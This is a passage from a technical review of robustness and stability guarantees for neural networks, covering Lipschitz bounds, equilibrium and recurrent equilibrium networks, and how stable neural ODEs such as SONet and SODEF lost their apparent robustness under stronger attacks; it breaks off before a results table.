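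Because LipNeXt's L is fixed, the theorem means that a LipNeXt with too few parameters has to underfit. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that ImageNet requires 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, more than any LipNeXt has, though they call this estimate highly speculative. It assumes 14 million images, the size of the full ImageNet collection, and an effective data dimension of about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. The 1,000-class benchmark has only 1.28 million training images, which lowers the estimate to between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰. The largest LipNeXt stores about 2 × 10⁹ weights, but orthogonality leaves only half of them free to vary, so it is at the lower end of that range.

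Such estimates depend almost entirely on the effective dimension. One study that Bubeck and Sellke cite puts it at about 40 for ImageNet, so 50 million parameters would be enough to meet the theorem's condition. The theorem also assumes inputs scaled to a length of about 1, whereas a mid-gray CIFAR-10 image has length 28. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a network with nd parameters can still have a huge Lipschitz constant, as ordinary networks do.

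The theorem also needs the data to satisfy isoperimetry, which formalizes the idea that Lipschitz functions are nearly constant on most of the data. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the same bound to some distributions with heavier tails, under an extra condition on the class of networks. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption but proves a weaker result. *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives the bound for general bounded data as a multiple of n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and so hardly grows with the amount of data. The same paper lists an extension from squared error to common classification losses, which brings the theory closer to networks like LipNeXt.

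### Certified segmentation

Lipschitz certificates also work for segmentation, where a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) computes a radius rᵢ for each correctly classified pixel from that pixel's margin, using the usual formula. It then bounds how many pixels' predicted classes an attacker can change at once.

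An attacker with budget ε can move the scores of all pixels together by at most L·ε. Changing the label of pixel i requires moving that pixel's scores by at least L·rᵢ. The squares of these movements add up across pixels, so the attacker can change the labels of a set of pixels only if the sum of their rᵢ² is at most ε². In the worst case, the attacker changes the pixels with the smallest radii first. For example, let four pixels have radii 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and let ε be 0.2, so that ε² is 0.04. The squared radii of the first two pixels sum to 0.02, and adding the third gives 0.06. At most two labels can change, although three pixels have a radius within the budget.

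This shared budget matters in large images. If every pixel had a radius of only 0.01, an attacker with ε = 36/255 could change at most 199 of the million pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 image. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every score change of the allowed size can result from some perturbation of the input.

Massena and colleagues certify an image of that size from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, in less than 0.1 seconds. They measured their method to be about 600 times as fast as randomized smoothing, with comparable certificates. One smoothing method for segmentation uses 153,600 noisy copies and takes 20 minutes per image.

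## Stability guarantees for recurrent and equilibrium networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, updating a hidden state with each input. It applies the same layer at every step, so if the layer's Lipschitz constant is above 1, a bound that multiplies this constant across steps grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. A useful guarantee has to show that the effect of earlier errors shrinks over later steps.

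### Energy functions prove settling, not robustness

The classic stability proofs for recurrent networks date from the early 1980s and come from John Hopfield and from Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg. Hopfield's continuous network follows the equation

dx/dt = −x + W·σ(x) + u,

where u is a constant input and σ is an increasing activation function such as tanh. The matrix W is symmetric, so any two neurons influence each other equally strongly. With y = σ(x), define the energy

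E = −½·yᵀWy − uᵀy + Σ G(yᵢ),

where G is a function whose derivative is the inverse of σ. The chain rule gives dE/dt = −Σ σ′(xᵢ)·(dxᵢ/dt)², so the energy falls until the state stops moving. Cohen and Grossberg proved the same for a broader family, in which each neuron can have its own rate and its own decay function. Hopfield used the equilibria as stored memories. The network starts from a damaged pattern and settles at a complete one.

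The energy function E depends on the input u, so changing the input changes E. The proof shows that the network settles for each input, but it does not compare the final states for different inputs. Take a single neuron, dx/dt = −x + 2·tanh(x) + u, that starts at 0. With u = 0.01 it settles near 1.93, and with u = −0.01 near −1.93, so a change of 0.02 in the input moves the final state by 3.85. Two inputs of opposite sign even closer to zero lead to final states almost as far apart, so the map from input to final state has no finite Lipschitz constant.

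### One factor for robustness and memory

Contraction rules out this behavior. Consider a network with one neuron that works in discrete steps:

x(t+1) = tanh(0.9·x(t) + 0.5·u(t)).

The slope of tanh never exceeds 1. If two runs have states that differ by Δx and inputs that differ by Δu, their next states therefore differ by at most 0.9·|Δx| + 0.5·|Δu|. Suppose that both runs start from the same state and that their inputs never differ by more than δ. Adding up the contributions of all earlier steps gives

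|Δx| ≤ 0.5·δ·(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5δ,

however long the sequence is. This bound is nearly exact for small inputs, where the slope of tanh is close to 1. If instead the inputs agree and only the starting states differ, the difference shrinks by a factor of at least 0.9 per step. After 22 steps, about a tenth of it is left.

The factor 0.9 thus determines both how far input errors can build up and how long past inputs affect the state. If it were 0.99, a starting difference could take 229 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size, and the bound on the state error would rise to 50δ. Reducing the input weight from 0.5 to 0.05 would bring the bound back to 5δ, but each input would then affect the state only a tenth as much.

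In 2019, John Miller and Moritz Hardt proved that a feedforward network can approximate any stable recurrent network, both for making predictions and during training by gradient descent. They call a recurrent network stable if its update shrinks differences between states by a fixed factor below 1. The example shows why the approximation works. The state always lies between −1 and 1, so a copy of the network that starts from 0 and reads only the last 22 inputs ends within 0.1 of the true state. With 44 inputs, it ends within 0.01. Written out step by step, that copy is a feedforward network with 22 or 44 layers that share their weights.

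In Miller and Hardt's experiments, stable networks often performed as well as unstable ones on standard sequence tasks. But a contracting network cannot do tasks that require storing a bit for an unlimited time, because this takes two states that stay apart under the same inputs, and any two states of a contracting network converge under the same inputs.

Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, are the best-known recurrent design, and they store information in a cell c that gates control:

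c(t+1) = f·c(t) + i·tanh(U·h(t) + W·u(t) + b), with h(t) = o·tanh(c(t)).

The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o take values between 0 and 1 that depend on the input and on h. Fabio Bonassi, Enrico Terzi and colleagues derived a condition in 2020 for input-to-state stability, which means that the effect of the starting state dies out and that the size of the inputs limits the size of the state. Let f̄, ī and ō be the largest values that the gates can reach, and let ‖U‖ be the largest sum of absolute entries in a row of U. Since |tanh(z)| ≤ |z|, the old cell contributes at most (f̄ + ī·ō·‖U‖)·|c| to the new one, so the condition is

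f̄ + ī·ō·‖U‖ < 1.

If all three gates can reach 0.9, ‖U‖ must stay below 0.123, so an LSTM with a long memory can satisfy the condition only with very weak recurrent weights. The condition also limits only the size of the state, not the difference between two runs. A condition that limits the difference is stricter because it must also account for how the gates respond to a perturbation.

### When an equilibrium network has exactly one solution

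If a contracting recurrent network receives the same input at every step, its state settles at a point that depends only on that input. An equilibrium network uses this point directly as its hidden state. For an input x it solves

z = σ(W·z + U·x + b)

and returns the output y = Wₒ·z + b_y. Ordinary feedforward networks are a special case. Stack all their hidden layers into one vector z, and W has nonzero blocks only where one layer feeds the next. Training needs little memory because the gradient depends only on the solution z and not on the steps that led to it.

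The equation may have no solution, or several. For one ReLU neuron, z = relu(2z + 1) has none, because 2z + 1 is larger than z for every z ≥ 0. The equation z = relu(2z − 1) has two, 0 and 1. A simple remedy is to keep the spectral norm of W below 1, but this excludes many harmless networks. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, require only that

I − ½·(W + Wᵀ) ⪰ m·I

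for some m > 0, which means that no eigenvalue of the symmetric part of W exceeds 1 − m. Large negative feedback is then allowed, as in z = relu(−10z + 1), whose only solution is 1/11. To satisfy the condition throughout training, Winston and Kolter write W = (1 − m)·I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ, where A and B are free matrices. Every choice of A and B gives a valid W, and every valid W has this form.

A unique solution is not always easy to reach. If a program applies the formula relu(−10z + 1) over and over, starting at 0, it alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Winston and Kolter therefore mix the old value with the new one in each step:

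z ← relu((1 − α)·z + α·(W·z + U·x + b)).

This iteration converges if α is small enough compared with the norm of I − W. In the example, setting α = 1/11 reaches the solution in one step. A second method, adapted from Peaceman–Rachford splitting, usually needs fewer steps and converges for every positive α, but it requires inverting a matrix that contains W.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, relax the condition by giving each neuron its own positive weight. They require a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries such that

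2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0,

where ≻ 0 means that all eigenvalues are positive. Winston and Kolter's condition is the case Λ = I. The difference matters even for simple networks. If one neuron feeds a second with weight 3 and there are no other connections, the network is feedforward and obviously has a unique solution, yet the condition with Λ = I fails. With weights of 1 for the receiving neuron and 3 for the sending one, the relaxed condition holds.

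Uniqueness follows from the slope inequality that LipSDP also uses. Suppose the same input has two solutions that differ by Δz. The values entering the neurons then differ by Δv = WΔz, and the slope inequality gives Δzᵀ·Λ·(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0. The matrix condition makes the same expression negative unless Δz = 0, so the two solutions must be equal.

### Lipschitz bounds for equilibrium networks

The relaxed condition implies a finite Lipschitz constant but gives no limit on its size. To guarantee an ℓ2 bound γ, Revay and colleagues subtract two terms, one for the output weights and one for the input weights:

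2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)·WₒᵀWₒ − (1/γ)·ΛUUᵀΛ ≻ 0.

For one neuron with z = tanh(0.9z + 0.5x) and output z, the inequality holds for some Λ exactly when γ > 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The number is the same for the recurrent network above, which settles at this z if its input stays at x.

A formula similar to Winston and Kolter's ensures that W satisfies the inequality, so ordinary training algorithms apply and the designer chooses γ in advance. By contrast, Revay and colleagues note that the semidefinite training method of Pauli and colleagues took almost 50 times as long as unconstrained training.

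Manchester and colleagues describe tests of these networks on MNIST. The proven bounds were nearly tight, since a search for bad inputs found amplification close to them. Under attacks of size 5, the bounded networks misclassified about 15% of the images, compared with 50% to 60% for the other networks. Bounding γ also lowered the error on clean images relative to a network guaranteed only to have a unique solution. The error rates under attack are empirical, but the known γ would also allow certified radii.

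If the budget limits the largest change in any pixel, an ℓ2 bound gives away a lot. A change of ε in each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has ℓ2 length 28ε. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (2021), by Saber Jafarpour and colleagues, derives ℓ∞ bounds directly. In its simplest form, the argument uses the number

μ = the largest value, over all neurons i, of wᵢᵢ + Σ |wᵢⱼ|,

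where the sum runs over all other neurons j. Let i be the neuron whose value changes most when the input changes by Δx. Its slope lies between 0 and 1, and no other neuron changes by more than |Δzᵢ|, so

|Δzᵢ| ≤ μ·|Δzᵢ| + ‖UΔx‖∞.

If μ is below 1, no neuron changes by more than ‖UΔx‖∞/(1 − μ). For the neuron with weights 0.9 and 0.5, this again gives 5. The diagonal entry wᵢᵢ keeps its sign in μ, so a neuron's negative feedback on itself lowers μ, although it would raise the norm of W. The published proof treats a negative μ as zero, which makes its bound slightly looser, and it also allows a separate scale for each neuron.

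*Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022) combines this bound with an interval bound, which takes a range for every pixel and computes, for each output, a range that must contain it. The paper uses both bounds to train and verify networks on MNIST.

### A Lyapunov-stable model without a certificate

*Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models* (Chu, Wei and colleagues, AAAI 2024) starts with a general equilibrium network, treats F(z) = f(z, x) − z as the velocity of a dynamical system, and trains a convex Lyapunov function V together with the network. Wherever V does not fall fast enough, a stability module subtracts a multiple of V's gradient from the velocity, just large enough to ensure dV/dt ≤ −c·V. Because this inequality then holds everywhere, the system's equilibrium is exponentially stable. A layer with orthogonal weights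 follows, to keep the states of different classes apart.

The theorem is valid for the modified system, but it establishes little about robustness to adversarial perturbations. For every image, the function V has its minimum at z = 0 and must decrease everywhere else, so the origin is the modified system's only equilibrium. This point is generally not the solution that the equilibrium network computed for the image. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, describe the restriction to a single equilibrium as a property of the same correction formula in earlier work.

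Lyapunov stability concerns a change in the starting state, but the solver usually starts from zero for every image. An attacker changes the image x, which changes the equation and moves its solution. Bounding that movement requires something like the γ or μ above. Chu and colleagues prove no such bound and report no certified radius.

The evidence that Lyapunov-stable equilibrium networks are robust comes from attacks. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of an ordinary equilibrium network from 87.7% to 11.1%, and that of the Lyapunov-stable one from 87.9% to 44.0%. Without the orthogonal layer, the stable model did slightly better, at 46.1%. On MNIST, the orthogonal layer raised accuracy under attack from 23.2% to 50.4%, but an older equilibrium network trained with interval bounds kept 94.6%.

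The attack was weak. It took at most 10 steps, and an ordinary ResNet-56 kept 36.6% accuracy under it, whereas strong attacks with this budget bring undefended networks close to zero. The stable model's accuracy also hardly depended on the budget, falling to 45.0% at 2/255 and only one more point at 8/255. This pattern is a common sign of gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to an attacker but adversarial perturbations still exist.

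With adversarial training added, the stable model reached 60.2% in the same test. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) used stronger attacks, including AutoAttack, and measured between 47% and 50% for several adversarially trained equilibrium networks, about the same as for an ordinary ResNet-18. The lower figures may reflect the stronger attacks more than differences between the models. Yang and colleagues also note that most work on certificates for equilibrium networks covers only monotone ones, which are guaranteed to have a unique solution.

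### Recurrent equilibrium networks

The recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, combines the two designs. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, define it by three equations:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B₁·w(t) + B₂·u(t) + bₓ

w(t) = σ(C₁·x(t) + D₁₁·w(t) + D₁₂·u(t) + b_v)

y(t) = C₂·x(t) + D₂₁·w(t) + D₂₂·u(t) + b_y

The state x carries information from step to step, u is the input, and y is the output. The neuron values w appear on both sides of the second equation, so each step contains an equilibrium network. All stable linear systems and all feedforward networks are RENs with particular weights.

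To prove contraction, compare two runs with the same inputs but different starting states. As a Lyapunov function, take V = Δxᵀ·P·Δx, where P is a positive definite matrix, and let S = 2·Δwᵀ·Λ·(Δv − Δw) be the slope term, which is never negative. The network is contracting if

V(t+1) − V(t) + S < 0

for all vectors Δx and Δw that are not both zero. Written out, this is the matrix inequality

[ P − AᵀPA, −C₁ᵀΛ − AᵀPB₁ ; −ΛC₁ − B₁ᵀPA, 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ − B₁ᵀPB₁ ] ≻ 0.

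The lower right block must itself be positive definite, which also guarantees a unique w at each step. Each combination of input and starting state therefore yields exactly one sequence of states. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) also stresses this property.

For a bounded gain, the inputs of the two runs may differ too, and the requirement becomes

V(t+1) − V(t) + S ≤ γ·‖Δu(t)‖² − (1/γ)·‖Δy(t)‖².

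When one adds this up over all steps, the intermediate values of V cancel. If both runs start from the same state, V begins at zero and cannot end below it, so

Σ ‖Δy(t)‖² ≤ γ² · Σ ‖Δu(t)‖².

The scalar network from above is a REN with A = 0, B₁ = 1, C₁ = 0.9 and D₁₂ = 0.5. If its output is the state, its smallest valid gain bound is 5, and the matrix test with P = Λ = 2 proves every bound above 5.

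The gain γ limits the total error over a sequence, not the error at each step. Suppose that γ = 10 and each of 1,024 inputs is off by δ. The total input error, the square root of the sum of squares, is 32δ, so the total output error is at most 320δ. All of that error could fall on a single step, because the gain only limits the root-mean-square error per step, which is at most 10δ. A contracting network also has a limit for each step, as the 5δ above shows, but γ alone does not provide it. If a network reads an image pixel by pixel and returns scores at the end, the total input error is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, and γ takes the place of L in the certified radius.

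### Weights that always satisfy the inequality

The matrix inequality contains products of unknowns, such as AᵀPA and ΛC₁, so it is not convex in the weights, P and Λ together. Even for linear systems the stable ones do not form a convex set. Manchester and colleagues give two stable systems whose average is unstable. Revay and colleagues solve this by multiplying the state equation by an invertible matrix E and the neuron equation by Λ. With the new unknowns F = EA, G = EB₁, M = ΛC₁ and N = ΛD₁₁, and a positive definite matrix Q, a sufficient condition is

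[ E + Eᵀ − Q, −Mᵀ, Fᵀ ; −M, 2Λ − N − Nᵀ, Gᵀ ; F, G, Q ] ≻ 0.

Every unknown now appears only linearly, so standard software can enforce the condition during training. Such programs become slow and numerically unreliable when a network has many neurons, as Harting and colleagues note. Revay and colleagues therefore reverse the procedure. They start with a free matrix X and compute

H = XᵀX + ε·I,

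where ε is a small positive constant. H is positive definite for every X, because zᵀHz = ‖Xz‖² + ε·‖z‖². They then set H equal to the matrix in the condition and read off the unknowns. The last row of blocks gives F, G and Q, and the first block of the second row gives −M. The diagonal of the middle block gives 2Λ, and the entries below that diagonal give −N. Finally, E = ½·(H₁₁ + Q + Y − Yᵀ), where H₁₁ is the upper left block and Y is another free matrix. Dividing out E and Λ recovers the weights of the REN.

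For example, the matrix H with rows (1, −0.9, 0), (−0.9, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1) has determinant 0.19 and is positive definite. Its blocks give E = Λ = Q = 1, F = 0, G = 1 and M = 0.9, which is the scalar network again. If the recurrent weight rises to 1, the determinant falls to 0 and the condition fails, at the same weight where the network stops contracting.

Contraction does not restrict the remaining weights. To guarantee a prescribed gain bound γ as well, the matrix H needs two additional terms, each scaled by 1/γ, one built from the input matrices and the other from the output matrices. In both cases, training can change all free matrices without constraint, and the guarantee holds throughout, including at initialization.

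In this construction, N has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, so each neuron depends only on earlier ones and a program can compute w one neuron at a time. Revay and colleagues also give a version with a full matrix N, but it needs an iterative solver and did not perform noticeably better in their tests.

A contracting network can estimate the state of a machine from a few sensors. If the network reproduces the machine's equations exactly, the machine's true trajectory is one of the network's possible runs, and every other run converges to it, even from a wrong starting guess. If the network's prediction for the next step is off by at most ρ and differences between runs shrink by a factor α per step, the error eventually stays below 2ρ/(1 − α) times a constant that depends on P. Revay and colleagues tested this on a simulated reaction that spreads along a line, with 51 states and one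 sensor in the middle. The network's estimate quickly reached the true state, while a plain simulation from the same wrong start never did. The runs are proved to converge, but training measures ρ only at sampled states, so the error bound also depends on how well those samples represent the other states.

### Accuracy and sensitivity compared with LSTMs

Revay and colleagues' main experiment uses vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet. A shaker under the wing excites the aircraft, three sensors record accelerations, and a network has to predict them from the shaker's input. The data consist of seven runs of 73,728 samples each, four for training and three for testing. Each network had about 118,000 weights, which allowed 340 neurons for a standard recurrent network, 170 for an LSTM, and 75 states with 150 neurons for a REN.

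The sensitivity estimate comes from gradient ascent, which searches for two input sequences whose outputs differ as much as possible relative to the difference between the inputs. This gives a lower bound on the true gain, while γ is a proven upper bound. The table shows both bounds for RENs without cycles among the neurons. The test error is the size of the prediction error divided by the size of the measured signal.

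| Proven gain bound γ | Largest gain found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none prescribed | 91.0 | 16.2% |

Making the network more robust by tightening the bound γ from 100 to 10 nearly doubles the error. Small bounds are close to the true gain, which is between 8.8 and 10 when γ = 10.

With a loose bound or none, the RENs were slightly more accurate than the LSTM and much less sensitive. In a separate comparison of four models under a small adversarial perturbation, the gains were 980, 290, 37 and 8.6. The two largest evidently belong to the standard recurrent network and the LSTM, since no REN in the tests exceeded 91. The LSTM's gain was therefore at least three times that of the most sensitive REN, which was at least as accurate.

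An earlier contracting design without the equilibrium layer (D₁₁ = 0) had an error of 24%, compared with 16% for the REN, so the layer's extra flexibility matters for accuracy. On a second benchmark, an electronic circuit with strong noise, the RENs had about 1% of the sensitivity of the standard recurrent network.

### A faster successor without the equilibrium layer

Solving for w at each step makes RENs slow on graphics processors, even when a program can go through the neurons one by one, because these processors are fast only when they do many calculations at once. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, set D₁₁ to zero and replace the activation function σ with a whole 1-Lipschitz feedforward network φ:

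w(t) = φ(C₁·x(t) + D₁₂·u(t) + b_v).

Contraction now follows from a small-gain argument. The linear part of the model turns the sequence of w's into the next inputs to φ. If this part has a gain below 1 and φ never enlarges a difference, every difference shrinks on each pass around the loop. In the scalar example, φ is tanh, which is 1-Lipschitz, and the linear part delays w by one step and multiplies it by 0.9.

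A free matrix again generates a linear part with the required gain, and any of the 1-Lipschitz designs described earlier can serve as φ. The experiments use Sandwich layers. Training adjusts both parts together and can shift scale from one to the other, so requiring separate limits for them is less restrictive than it may seem.

Barbara and colleagues compared R2DNs with RENs that had a similar number of weights. Across five tasks, R2DNs were 14 to 46 times as fast at prediction. Averaged over the trained models, one step of the F-16 task took 12.6 microseconds with an R2DN and 283 with a REN. Classifying a CIFAR-10 image, supplied as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, took 10.8 milliseconds with an R2DN and 157 with a REN. R2DNs were slightly less accurate on the F-16 data and CIFAR-10, but more accurate in the state-estimation task.

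These tests cover only contracting models without a prescribed gain. Contraction implies that some finite gain exists, but robustness depends on its value, and the F-16 results for RENs show how much accuracy can drop when the gain is small. Barbara and colleagues give a formula for R2DNs with a chosen gain bound γ, but it requires D₂₂ = 0, which removes the direct linear path from input to output. They expect this may limit accuracy when γ is small.

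## Two stable neural ODEs whose measured robustness did not hold

A neural ODE replaces a stack of layers with a differential equation, so stability theory applies to it directly. SONet (2020) and SODEF (2021) are neural ODE classifiers that were published with stability theorems and measurements of high accuracy under attack. Different attacks later removed most of SONet's apparent robustness and all of SODEF's gain over the network it was built on. SONet's designers ran the later attacks on SONet themselves.

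### How a neural ODE computes its output

The hidden state z of a neural ODE follows dz/dt = f(z), where f is a small network with learned weights. The starting state z(0) is the input image or features that earlier layers extract from it. The output is the state at a fixed time T, which a last layer turns into scores.

There is usually no formula for z(T), so a program called a solver approximates the path in steps. The Euler method, on which the convex-potential layer is based, moves the state by h·f(z), where h is the step size. Ten Euler steps are equivalent to ten residual layers that share their weights. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, RK4, evaluates f four times per step and is much more accurate. For example, if dx/dt = −x and x starts at 1, the exact state at time 1 is 0.368, while one Euler step of size 1 gives 0 and one RK4 step gives 0.375.

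Both methods use a fixed step size h. An adaptive solver chooses h during the calculation, so its step sizes depend on the input. The most common one, DOPRI5, computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order estimate at each step and divides their difference by a user-set tolerance. If the result, err, is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it repeats the step with a smaller h. In both cases it multiplies h by about 0.9·err^(−1/5), so an err of 32 cuts h to 45% of its previous value.

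*On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, an early study by Yan, Du and colleagues, found neural ODEs more robust to attack than ordinary convolutional networks, but much less robust than adversarially trained ones. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) credits part of this robustness to adaptive solvers, arguing that their error control also limits the error from a perturbation. But the solver's tolerance limits the numerical error along one path without limiting how far apart two paths from different starting states can end.

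### SONet's skew-symmetric design

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, split the state of each block into two parts, x and z, which drive each other:

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

The damping γ is a small positive number, and the block's output is z at time t₀. In most blocks both parts start at the block's input.

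In the simplified case without σ and γ, the stacked state y = (x, z) follows dy/dt = Ay, where A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). The squared length of y changes at the rate 2·yᵀAy, which is zero because A is skew-symmetric, so y keeps its length. Because the system is linear, the difference between two paths obeys the same equation and also keeps its length. Both x and z start at the input, so this difference is √2 times as long as the difference between the two inputs, and the linear block has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2.

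The theorem covers the full block for any activation function with a positive slope. It states that for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that two inputs within ε of each other give outputs within δ of each other, whatever the running time t₀.

Any neural ODE with a Lipschitz-continuous f has such an ε for a fixed running time, because its output depends continuously on its starting state. The theorem adds only that the same ε works for all running times, but the solver in the experiments always stops at time 1. The theorem also gives no value for ε, so it does not certify a robustness radius.

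### SONet under four attacks

Huang and colleagues trained SONet on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. They also built SOBlock, a ResNet-10 with only its first convolution replaced by a stable ODE block, and trained a standard ResNet-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under perturbation. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 64-channel versions, with an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). For TRADES, it uses the more robust of the two settings.

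| Network | No attack | Gradient attack, 20 steps | Gradient attack, 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| ResNet-10 with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

The gradient attack is projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack also uses gradients, but of the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong-class score. SPSA uses no gradients and instead estimates how to change the image by comparing the network's scores on randomly perturbed copies.

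SONet is 13 points more accurate than the TRADES network on clean images and looks 16 points more robust against a 20-step gradient attack. Under the other attacks, it is less robust than the TRADES network. SONet's true robust accuracy is at most 11.20%, and SOBlock's is zero.

An attacker who knows a network's gradients can do everything that an attacker without them can, so SPSA, which works without them, should be weaker than a gradient attack. As expected, the TRADES network keeps 66% accuracy under SPSA and 45% under 20 gradient steps, but SONet keeps only 15% under SPSA and 62% under the gradient steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this reversal among the signs of gradient masking.

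### What changing the solver did

Huang and colleagues then trained SOBlock with different solvers on a larger base network, and did the same with a plain neural ODE that lacks the skew-symmetric design. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Solver | No attack | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler, fixed step | 94.41 | 0 | 0 |
| SOBlock | RK4, fixed step | 92.06 | 0 | 0 |
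| SOBlock | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 |
| Plain neural ODE | Euler, fixed step | 87.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain neural ODE | RK4, fixed step | 87.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41 | 42.69 | 13.14 |

The stability theorem concerns the differential equation, which is the same for every solver. If the equation made SOBlock robust, any reasonably accurate solver, fixed-step or adaptive, should preserve that robustness. A single Euler step may be too crude to test this, but RK4 is accurate to fourth order, and the network using it also fell to 0%. The plain neural ODE, which has no stability theorem, also appears robust with an adaptive solver. The apparent robustness therefore depends on the adaptive solver, and the Carlini–Wagner and SPSA results show that it is false.

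Huang and colleagues attribute the masking to the solver's steps, which shift as the attack changes the image. In one plain neural ODE with tolerance 0.1, the solver placed its only intermediate point at time 0.262 after the attack's first step and at 0.244 after its thousandth. With tolerance 0.001, the solver added an extra step during the attack. The attacker therefore computes the gradient of a slightly different calculation from the one the solver will perform on the changed image.

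This explanation is probably incomplete. Lowering the tolerance by a factor of 100 should remove most of the disturbance, yet SOBlock still kept 64% accuracy under the 20-step attack. With Bosh3, a third-order adaptive solver, accuracy fell only from 66.0% to 65.0%. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeds even though it also computes its gradients through the adaptive solver. The cross-entropy loss may be part of the problem, because it is almost flat when a network is very confident, so small numerical errors can determine the direction of its gradient. The "might" in the paper's title suits the evidence on the cause, but the evidence that SONet and SOBlock are not robust is much stronger.

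### SODEF's penalties and its own impossibility lemma

SODEF, introduced in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021), aims for several stable equilibria, which avoids the collapse of a fully contracting network. It places the neural ODE after a complete feature extractor, such as a pretrained image classifier without its last layer. The extractor turns the image into a feature vector z₀, the ODE runs from z₀ until time T, and a fixed last layer computes the class scores. That layer has one unit vector per class, spread as far apart as possible. For ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is −1/9.

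Training adds three penalties to the usual loss. With J for the Jacobian of f at z₀, they are

‖f(z₀)‖₂ + 0.05·exp(Σ Jᵢᵢ) + 0.05·exp(Σ (−|Jᵢᵢ| + Σ |Jᵢⱼ|)),

where the innermost sum runs over all j other than i. The term ‖f(z₀)‖₂ is small when the feature vector is close to an equilibrium. The next term favors negative entries on the diagonal of J, and the last favors diagonal entries that outweigh the rest of their row. If both properties hold in every row, a classical theorem guarantees that all eigenvalues of J have negative real parts. An equilibrium with such a Jacobian attracts every path that starts close enough to it.

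Ideally, every feature vector would be a stable equilibrium. Kang and colleagues prove that this is possible for finitely many vectors but not when the features fill a region of space. If f is continuous and zero at almost every point of an open region, then f and its Jacobian are zero throughout the region, so a perturbed state stays where the perturbation put it instead of returning.

They therefore require only that ‖f(z₀)‖ be small on average, and prove that some f satisfies this together with the conditions on J. Their construction chooses a point z* for each class and sets f(z) = −β·(z − z*) on that class's features, with β small enough to keep f small. This system is stable but may hardly move, so meeting the conditions does not guarantee useful damping. For example, if features lie up to 10 away from z* and f must stay below 0.1, then β can be at most 0.01, and by time 5 the system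 has shrunk a perturbation by only 5%.

### The transfer attack on SODEF

In the main test, Kang and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with TRADES as the feature extractor and set T = 5. They reported that adding SODEF raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and from 59.42% to 67.75% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and their separate results already suggested gradient masking. Square, the only one that uses no gradients, was the weakest attack against the TRADES network on its own, leaving 59.1% accuracy. It was the strongest against SODEF, leaving 62.2%, while the three gradient-based attacks left 64.2%, 70.9% and 82.9%.

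In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) avoided using SODEF's gradients by attacking the TRADES network and giving the resulting images to SODEF. Transfer attacks like this often work when two networks share most of their weights. Kang and colleagues had tried this with AutoAttack's images, but AutoAttack returns the original image if the attack fails or the network already misclassified it. Since the TRADES network resists many attacks, most of the transferred images had no perturbation. AutoAttack also stops perturbing an image once its class changes, so the images it did alter often lay just past the TRADES network's decision boundary.

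Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, for 100 steps with each of three losses. They kept the most harmful image found, even when it did not fool the TRADES network. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 test images.

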